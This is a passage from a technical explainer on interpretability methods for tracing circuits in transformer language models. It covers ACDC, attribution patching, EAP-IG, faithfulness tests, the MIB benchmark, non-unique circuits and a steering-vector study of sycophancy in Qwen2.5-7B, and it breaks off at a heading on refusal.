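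They separately traced the circuits for objects in the description and for objects added by a "put" sentence. The two circuits shared a fair number of heads in groups A and B but very few in groups C and D. The researchers then exchanged heads between the circuits, one group at a time, to test whether each group did the same job in both. The exchange worked best for group D, even though the circuits shared almost none of its heads. Two circuits can therefore do the same job with different heads, which comparing lists of heads would not reveal.

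The study also found that the model doesn't keep a running record of what every box contains. Probes at the last token could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, but accuracy stayed below 30% for locating the objects mentioned in the prompt across all boxes. The model seems to gather the information it needs only once it reaches the question.

### Pruning edges one at a time

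Path patching works well for a particular pair of components, but testing every pair takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), because the embedding and every component can send output to each later component, and each attention head has three separate inputs.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model as the circuit and goes through the components from output to input. For each edge $e$ into a component, it replaces the clean value with the corrupted one and removes the edge permanently if

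$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

Here $G$ is the full model and $H$ is the circuit so far, in which removed edges carry corrupted values. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the prompts. The threshold $\tau$ sets how much extra error the researcher will accept for each removed edge, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

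Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But it did less well at finding components that work against the answer. On the indirect object task, it missed the negative name movers when it optimized the logit difference, because removing them improves that measure. When it used the divergence instead, it found them only at very small thresholds.

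The results can also depend on the order in which the algorithm tests edges. If two heads do the same job, removing the first doesn't change the output, but the second then becomes essential. The circuit therefore includes only the head tested later.

### Estimating every edge from gradients

Attribution patching avoids running a separate experiment for each edge. It uses one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, to get the slope of the logit difference with respect to every internal value. If the model behaved linearly between the clean and corrupted runs, multiplying a vector's change by that slope would give the exact effect of patching it.

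Nanda introduced this for activations in general, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to rank all of a model's edges. For an edge from sender $u$ to receiver $v$, the estimated change in the logit difference $M$ is

$$\Delta M_{u \to v} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M ,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to the receiver's input in the clean run. This estimates the effect of corrupting the edge. Taking the gradient in the corrupted run and reversing the subtraction estimates the effect of restoring it.

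Nanda found the gradient approximation decent for small changes, such as a single head's output, but poor for large ones, such as a whole residual-stream vector, which seriously limits its use for tracing an entire intermediate state. The estimates can be far off even for single edges. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the results of actual patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and, on average, overestimated effects by about a factor of two.

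### One state, one head and one neuron

A small example shows where the error comes from. Let the state at the last position be $h = (2, 1)$ and the direction that favors the answer be $u = (0.5, -0.5)$, and leave out normalization. The state reaches the output by three routes:

- **Directly.** It contributes $u \cdot h = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.
- **Through a head.** The head's output-value matrix adds the two entries of $h$ and writes the sum into the first entry, giving (3, 0). The head attends to this position with a fixed weight of 0.8, so it adds (2.4, 0) to the stream and contributes 1.2.
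- **Through a neuron.** The neuron works in parallel with the head, so it reads $h$ and not the head's output. It reads along (1, −1) with a bias of −0.5, which gives $2 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. It passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (this function is called a ReLU). It writes along (0, 2), so it adds (0, 1) and contributes −0.5.

The total is $0.5 + 1.2 - 0.5 = 1.2$. We can check this by setting $h$ to zero. The head then adds nothing, and the neuron's input is −0.5, so its output is also zero. The logit difference falls from 1.2 to zero.

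Path patching recovers each part separately. Zeroing only what the neuron reads raises the logit difference from 1.2 to 1.7, so the neuron was contributing −0.5. Zeroing only what the head reads lowers the logit difference from 1.2 to zero, so the head was contributing 1.2.

Now estimate the same contributions by multiplying $h$ by the gradient, which is attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value:

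| Route | True contribution | Gradient taken at $h$ | Gradient taken at zero | Gradient averaged from zero to $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Neuron | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The first two routes are linear, so every method gets them right. At $h$ the neuron is active, and each extra unit of input lowers the logit difference by 1. The state supplies one unit of input, so the gradient method scores the neuron at −1.0. But half of that unit only cancels the bias and has no effect on the output. At zero the neuron is inactive and its slope is zero, so the gradient method misses the neuron's effect.

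Averaging the slope as the state grows from zero to $h$ fixes both errors. The neuron is inactive for the first half of that growth and active for the second half, so its average slope is half its slope at $h$, which gives −0.5.

The three contributions add up only because the routes are parallel. Suppose the neuron came after the head and also read the head's output. Its input would be $4.4 - 1 - 0.5 = 2.9$, and it would contribute −2.9. Zeroing only what it reads directly from $h$ would change the logit difference by 1.0, and zeroing only what it reads from the head would change it by 2.4. These changes sum to 3.4, which is larger than the neuron's whole contribution. Scores for single edges can therefore add up to more or less than their combined effect, even when each is measured exactly.

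### Averaging gradients between two runs

Hanna and colleagues apply the same averaging to whole models in a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps and takes the gradient at each one:

$$\Delta M_{u \to v} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right),$$

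where $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The blends in between don't correspond to any real text. They matter because a component whose slope is zero in the clean run usually has a nonzero slope somewhere along the way if it affects the difference at all.

A finite number of steps can leave some error. In the example above, with five steps, the neuron is active at three of them, which gives −0.6 instead of −0.5 and a total of 1.1. Ten steps give the exact answer if the slope counts as zero at the point where the neuron switches on. Hanna and colleagues use five steps.

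On six tasks with GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG scores correlated with the results of real patching at above 0.8, and the plain gradient scores had a lower correlation on every task. EAP-IG did not consistently reduce the typical size of the errors, and its gain came mainly from ranking the most important edges better. On a subject-verb agreement task, the plain method undervalued the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, and the circuits it selected were useless without that edge.

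The difference in cost is large. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, which gives these figures for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, or patching each edge separately | About 32,500 | 0 | About 32,500 |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 4 |
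| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 | 5 | 16 |

The gap widens in larger models, because they have more edges and each pass takes more compute. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, count 195,865 edges in Qwen3-8B, even without the layers before the one they study. They also adapt EAP-IG to begin at an intermediate state. They add a vector to the state at a middle layer in ten increasing steps, rather than blending two prompts, and average the gradients over those steps, much as the example above does with $h$.

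Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) avoid gradients in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. They split each vector into a part that comes from the chosen source and a remainder, then carry both parts through every layer. This takes seconds, while ACDC often takes hours. But the split depends on rules that the researchers had to choose. For example, they divide a layer's bias between the two parts in proportion to their size, and a different rule would credit the source with a different amount.

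Given these errors, the gradient methods are best for narrowing the search. Nanda suggests checking the highest-scoring candidates with real patching. Wrongly including an edge then adds only a little work, but an edge left out by mistake may never be tested. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges that survived a gradient screen gave better results than the screen alone.

Even with an accurate list of edges, the researcher still has to work out what information passes along them. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies these methods to a model that is not a transformer, calls this the methods' major downside. Wang and colleagues could name the heads they found because they also studied attention patterns, tested what the heads copied, and built sentences that reversed one signal at a time. All of this required a guess about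 what the intermediate states meant.

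## How can one tell whether a traced circuit is the right one?

A search with ACDC or EAP-IG always returns a list of edges, whether or not the model computes its answer that way. To test the list, researchers usually replace everything outside the circuit, run the model, and check whether the behavior remains. A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism or include parts that do nothing.

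### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. Let $M$ be the full model, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit $C$ without the components in $K$. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the output of every head outside $C$ is fixed at its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
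- Completeness: $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other circuit components for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

Suppose two heads, A and B, each carry "spider" to the end of the prompt. The logit difference is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. The circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, since it also gives 3. But it is incomplete, because removing A leaves the circuit with 0, while the model still has B and gives 3. The circuit with both heads is complete. It is also minimal, although removing A alone changes nothing, because removing A once B is gone lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. Removing a useless head would make no difference, whatever else one removed.

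Wang and colleagues' circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the behavior. Checking completeness in full is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. They tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit did well on both. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, and found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the model's full logit difference. Every component passed the minimality test, though some barely did, changing the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

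They also tested a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the answer. It came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit did, but removing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. Choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the less complete circuit.

### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness score means little without knowing what an arbitrary circuit of the same size would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compare a circuit with many randomly drawn ones and ask whether it is more faithful than, say, 90% of them. They also use three stricter tests:

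- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should outscore each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the network does on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to how well the full model does.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning a compiler had written a known program directly into a transformer's weights.

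| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (Alice and Bob) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. It considers only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that scores even slightly lower than the model on nearly every prompt fails. The circuits from trained models were still far better than random ones. Shi and colleagues also found that they could remove 20% of the edges from two of the trained models' circuits with little effect, so part of the problem is that researchers had included too many edges.

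### The MIB benchmark

Papers on circuit discovery have tended to use their own tasks and scores, which makes the methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark with a public leaderboard and a secret test set. It uses four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Not every model can do every task, which leaves twelve pairs:

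| Task | Models | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | All four | 4 |
| Addition and subtraction | Llama | 2 |
| Multiple-choice questions about an object's color | All except GPT-2 | 3 |
| Grade-school science, easy set | Gemma, Llama | 2 |
| Grade-school science, hard set | Llama | 1 |

Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

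where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its value from the corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit gives the same logit difference as the model. Each method has to rank all the components or edges, and the benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes from that ranking, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, which the benchmark summarizes in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, so zero is best.

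A circuit that leaves out the heads that work against the right answer can have a larger logit difference than the full model. This improves the circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score.

Among the methods tested in 2025, EAP-IG did best on average. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the hard science questions, while random rankings scored between 0.68 and 0.75. One method that uses only the similarity between vectors, with no intervention, did worse than random in a few cases. Patching each edge exactly wasn't always better than estimating its effect from gradients. On the Alice-and-Bob task, exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for exact patching, because it is slow. Another possible reason is that testing edges one at a time doesn't predict well what happens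 when many are removed together.

In a competition on the benchmark later that year, the most effective approaches combined rankings from several methods or filtered out components with unstable contributions, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

The method at the top of the leaderboard in September 2026 learns its ranking by gradient descent. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component $i$ a trainable score $s_i$. At each training step, they pick a random budget $k$ and compute

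$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k,$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each component then outputs a blend: a share $\alpha_i$ of its normal output and a share $1 - \alpha_i$ of its output on the corrupted prompt. Training adjusts the scores to make the logit difference as large as possible. Because the budget keeps changing, a single set of scores has to work for circuits of every size, and each smaller circuit sits inside the larger ones like a Russian doll.

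Matryoshka attribution averaged a CPR of 5.6 on the leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits produced logit differences several times larger than the model's own. This is unsurprising, because training maximizes the logit difference without limiting it to the model's value. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR is unbounded and that large circuits dominate it. They add a measure that gives small circuits more weight and counts only how often the right answer outscores the alternative. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution either leads or comes close behind integrated gradients, depending on the kind of component.

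CMD gives a different ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) tested the Matryoshka circuits released for whole components and summed $1 - \text{CMD}$ over the twelve pairs. Out of a perfect total of 12, the Matryoshka circuits scored 1.0 and circuits from the paper's own method scored 9.1. I think CMD is more relevant for tracing, because a trace should explain the logit difference the model actually produced, including whatever made it smaller.

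### When the score favors the worse circuit

All these scores share a potential problem. Replacing what lies outside a circuit also changes the inputs of what lies inside.

Suppose a neuron in the circuit fires when its total input exceeds 3. The "spider" state supplies 2, and a head outside the circuit supplies another 2, so the neuron normally fires. If the experimenter replaces that head's output with zero, or with a value of 0.5 from another prompt, the total drops to 2 or 2.5 and the neuron stays off. The circuit then scores poorly even though the neuron does take input from the "spider" state. A different circuit that doesn't rely on this neuron could score higher.

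Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion and measured how often it might lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They gave each circuit the usual faithfulness score, based on how far its output probabilities were from the model's on 100 prompts. They also measured its behavior on 100 new prompts by how often it gave the same answer as the intact model, including the model's mistakes. For the greater-than task, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid later year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better behavior has the lower faithfulness score.

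They began with published circuits for four language-model tasks, without using a discovery method, and swapped some of the circuits' components for others from outside. The results are a strong reason not to use zeros as replacement values. When the values came from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. With zeros, it misranked 53.4% of the pairs on the greater-than task, and the circuit with the higher score did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

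They then ran four discovery methods on the same tasks, up to 30 times each, and compared the circuits that each method returned:

| Method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss of behavior in those pairs | Misranked, average values | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
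| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Changing the score didn't solve the problem. With values from other prompts, the misranking rate across all four methods was 18.0% for the probability-based score, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher.

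The average losses in the table are small, though. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so some of these reversals could be chance. Others could arise because the two measures capture different things. A small shift in probability can change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied, while a much larger shift may leave it unchanged when one candidate is far ahead.

To test whether the replaced signals caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from these tasks and a set of artificial models. They chose pairs that remained misranked on the new prompts and whose circuits differed in behavior by at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 pairs, the score then favored the better circuit, both on the prompts used to choose which connections to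 restore and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to one component, was enough.

This is good evidence that the surrounding context can determine which circuit looks better. It is weaker evidence about how often context is the main cause, because the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to work. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored signals may also carry information the circuit could not have computed itself. Their measure of behavior also comes from circuits running with replaced surroundings, so it does not measure the mechanism directly either.

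### Self-repair

Removing a component can also give a misleading result when the rest of the model compensates, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do for the name movers. McGrath and colleagues called this self-repair the Hydra effect. When this happens, a test that removes one component at a time will understate what that component normally does.

Philosophers of causation have a standard example of this. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. The usual remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, in which case the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

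Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this remedy to circuits. They corrupt a set of components $S$ while holding some later components $W$, called witnesses, at their clean values:

$$E(S \mid W) = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y(S \text{ corrupted},\; W \text{ clean}),$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference. With no witnesses, this is ordinary activation patching. With every later component as a witness, it measures only the direct contribution. Since nobody knows beforehand which components will compensate, the researchers average over many choices of $S$ and $W$. In GPT-2, ordinary patching gave the name movers an effect of 0.14 and the backup heads 0.74, as if the backups were more important. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

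Averaging over many sets is too slow for large models, so they built a method called JuntaLearner that learns which sets to test:

1. Give each attention head a trainable score.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the $k$ highest heads as a set.
3. Corrupt the whole set at once, with or without witnesses, and measure the drop in the logit difference.
4. Adjust the scores so that sets with large effects become more likely.
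5. Repeat with smaller and smaller $k$, then rank the heads by the gradients recorded along the way.

Starting with large sets of heads lets the method detect heads that matter only together, such as a name mover and its backup. The later, smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that were merely in the same set.

The researchers tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", which is the damage from corrupting the circuit as a share of the damage from corrupting all heads. They also measured "net", which subtracts the average damage to the model's other tasks. The figures below are averages over the fifteen pairs of model and task, with extra weight on small circuits:

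| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner beat the gradient methods, but with one setting per model it was barely better than patching single heads, which ignores interactions. The tuned figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best settings separately for each task and measure. The clearest gain is speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97 minutes.

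The witnesses also may not help much in practice. Holding all the eligible ones fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama, while in Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the other two. Starting with large sets of components and shrinking them helped in every model, so testing components together seems to matter more than blocking the repair.

The net scores show that a faithful circuit may not be specific to its task. In Qwen3, EAP-IG ranked many of the same heads highly for different tasks, so removing them damaged other abilities at least as much as the one under study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a similar overlap in circuits made of whole components, which were largely the same MLP layers whatever the task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied from one input to the next. A trace of the spider prompt that lists "MLP 0" and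 "MLP 5" may therefore be correct but reveal little about how the model processes spiders or legs.

### Several circuits for one behavior

More than one circuit might pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means the tests allow only one. They used networks small enough to check every possibility.

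One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to assign every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. Most are incompatible with one another, because they attribute different algorithms to the network or put the same algorithm in different neurons.

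Getting the right answer on four possible inputs (plus some noise) is a lenient test, so the researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as its intermediate steps should. With two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't single one out either.

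*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same in language models as in these toy networks. If the effects of edges roughly add up, a circuit's output depends on the sum of its edges' contributions. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 edges out of 40, so many different choices must have almost the same sum. When the model favors the right answer by a wide margin, these small differences don't change its answer. The proof assumes that the model behaves approximately linearly near the prompt, which may not hold when a circuit's surroundings change a lot.

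*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the problem persisted in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied pretrained models from three families, testing every subset of each group of neurons that a researcher might report as a circuit. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is mildly encouraging for a prompt like the spider one, if the model is confident of "8".

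Another reply is that different circuits may carry out the same computation with different parts, as the title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests. In Tang and colleagues' box-tracking circuits, the early heads differed, but the researchers could exchange them. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from different reasonable choices of analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether two circuits amount to one mechanism, for example by exchanging their parts.

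Méloux and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the circuit need not be unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If the aim is to predict or change a model's output, any circuit that does so reliably may be good enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly recommends treating a discovered circuit as a tool for intervening on the model unless researchers have ruled out the alternatives. But to find out whether the model represented "spider" as an intermediate step toward "8", researchers do need to rule out the circuit that goes directly from "webs" and "legs" to "8".

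Additional interventions can sometimes show which circuit is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two internal variables A and B that both copy it, and an output that is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all predict the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, both of which are incomplete. If A is set to 1 while $X$ is 0, the model outputs 1 but the circuit {B} predicts 0, which rules out {B}. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. Without these experiments, one can report only that either pathway is consistent with the data.

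Real models have far more than two pathways, so some alternatives will usually remain. *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind their conclusions. For activation patching, two of these are that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that patching doesn't activate a dormant one. Self-repair in GPT-2 violates the second assumption, so it is worth stating even when it looks harmless.

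### Models with known mechanisms

A more direct check is to build a model with a known mechanism and see whether a method finds it. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 such transformers. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, describe how to make one. A researcher writes a short program in a language whose operations match a transformer's, and a compiler turns it into weights. These weights look nothing like a trained model's, so the researcher then trains a new transformer to do the same computation in the same components, with more natural weights.

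Because the true edges are known, one can measure how likely a method is to rank a random true edge above a random false one. This probability, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Mueller and colleagues built a model of this kind for the Alice-and-Bob task. On this model, the version of EAP-IG that did best across MIB's ordinary models scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP at 0.73 to 0.78, while a version that needs more compute scored 0.81. Exact patching of single edges scored 0.28, well below chance. The methods rank differently on ordinary models, so a method that reproduces behavior well isn't guaranteed to find the right edges.

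Scores on other models with known circuits can be much higher. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize circuit edges from examples. On 16 unseen cases, its median score was 0.946. Another method they adapted, which fits each case separately, reached 0.950. They describe both methods as competitive with ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, which they ran on the same cases, but don't claim that they are better.

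InterpBench also shows that behavior alone can fail to distinguish the true circuit from others. On ten of its models, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with EAP-IG circuits of the same size. The known circuits gave the same answers as the intact model 97.3% to 100% of the time. The EAP-IG circuits averaged 99.7% to 100%, and they did at least as well as the known circuit on all ten models.

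*InterpBench* presents its models as a worst-case check, on the grounds that a method that fails on them won't work on a leading language model. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method will work on one. The models are very small, and each runs one algorithm, so a method never has to separate the circuit under study from thousands of others that share its components. Their circuits are also clean because researchers built them in. The circuits that Shi and colleagues tested in trained models might have failed because researchers had drawn them badly, or because those models have no sharply bounded circuit for the task. Tests on a model with a built-in circuit can't show which explanation is right. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

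## How is a circuit traced forward from a chosen state?

The circuits in the earlier sections run from the prompt to the output, passing through intermediate states. To trace a particular state, a researcher can cut the network at that state and search for one circuit that builds it and another that carries it to the logits. Researchers have mostly tried this with steering vectors, which they add to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. They can trace a steering vector without knowing what it means. A simple way to make one is to take the average state on one kind of text and subtract the average state on another.

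### Cutting the network at one direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, applied this design to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They fix a layer and a direction $v$ of length 1 that relates to some trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to please the user with agreement and praise. The state's coordinate along that direction is the single number $z = v \cdot h$. If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 0)$, the coordinate is 3. They then do five things:

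1. Change the coordinate and check that the model's behavior changes.
2. Disturb the coordinate and find the earlier edges that can restore it. These edges form the reconstruction circuit.
3. Add a steering vector at the chosen layer and find the later edges that carry its effect to the output. These form the transmission circuit.
4. Restore or replace only the coordinate, leave the rest of the state alone, and measure how much of the behavior follows.
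5. Search for an ordinary circuit from input to output, as a comparison.

All the searches use EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect by averaging gradients between two runs.

Steering complicates the third step because it changes the whole reply. Once two replies contain different words, comparing them token by token means little. The researchers therefore give the steered and unsteered models the same partial reply and compare which next token each ranks highest. They skip positions where the top token is the same. At the other positions, the circuit has to account for the logit difference between the two top tokens.

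Each circuit $C$ gets two scores. The first is faithfulness, calculated with the same ratio as in MIB, and the researchers count a circuit as faithful if it reaches 85%. The second measures necessity:

$$N(C) = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{only } C \text{ corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})},$$

where $m$ is the coordinate or logit difference under study. Suppose a coordinate is 10 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. If it is 9 when only the circuit is clean and 2 when only the circuit is corrupted, then faithfulness is 90% and necessity is 80%. For transmission, the steered run counts as clean and the unsteered run as corrupted.

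### Sycophancy

To find a direction for sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu asked the model the same questions under two instructions, one to be sycophantic and one not to be. They averaged the layer-20 states over each reply and took the difference. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the sycophancy of replies from 0 to 100.

The transmission circuit was small. It had 2,998 of the 70,157 possible edges from layer 20 onward, and it scored 91.6% for faithfulness and 99.7% for necessity. The researchers also let the model write its own replies to 64 new questions:

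| Condition | Mean sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 80.2 |
| Steering through the whole model | 38.7 |
| Steering through the 2,998 edges only | 39.4 |
| Steering through a random circuit of the same size | 79.7 |
| Steering with the 2,998 edges blocked | 80.0 |
| Steering with the random circuit blocked | 37.0 |

Almost all of the steering effect therefore passes through about 4% of the edges.

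The reconstruction circuit seemed just as small at first, since the 3,000 highest-ranked edges recovered 97.9% of the coordinate. But some of these edges fed directly into the coordinate, and the set did not form complete paths from the input, so it left the earlier computation unexplained, as restoring a late MLP's output does. When the researchers required complete paths, their largest circuit, with 14,656 edges, reached only 77.1% faithfulness. For a second direction, taken from the end of the prompt at layer 15, a connected circuit passed 85% but needed 16,451 edges.

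These searches changed only the coordinate, whereas a real instruction not to flatter the user also changes much else in the state. Comparing the two instructions directly gave even larger circuits. With 200,000 edges, a connected circuit from the input to the coordinate still fell just short of 85%. For the full path from instruction to answer, blocking a circuit of 9,776 edges lowered the sycophancy score from 82.0 to 20.4, but keeping only that circuit gave a score of 27.4. The circuit was therefore necessary but far from sufficient. A circuit of 99,979 edges could produce most of the behavior by itself, scoring 75.1 compared with the normal 80.5.

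Some edges that matter also seem to have little to do with the chosen direction. Blocking a set of 50 edges lowered the score from 80.2 to 45.9, while blocking a random set lowered it to 72.0. Yet those 50 edges accounted for only 8.7% of the difference in the coordinate between the two instructions.

The researchers then tested the coordinate itself. They ran the model with the sycophantic instruction and replaced the coordinate at each position in the reply with its value under the other instruction:

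$$h^{+} + v\,\big(v \cdot (h^{-} - h^{+})\big),$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the states under the sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. They measured how strongly the model preferred a stored sycophantic answer to a stored normal one. Replacing the coordinate removed 29.7% of the difference that the instructions make. Replacing everything except the coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. The rest may reach the answer through the states at the prompt's own tokens, which this test left unchanged.

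A share of 29.7% is large for one direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions, but most of the instruction's effect on the model's preference doesn't depend on this direction. Anyone who had seen only the steering results could easily have concluded that the direction and its 2,998 edges were how the model produces sycophancy.

### Refusal

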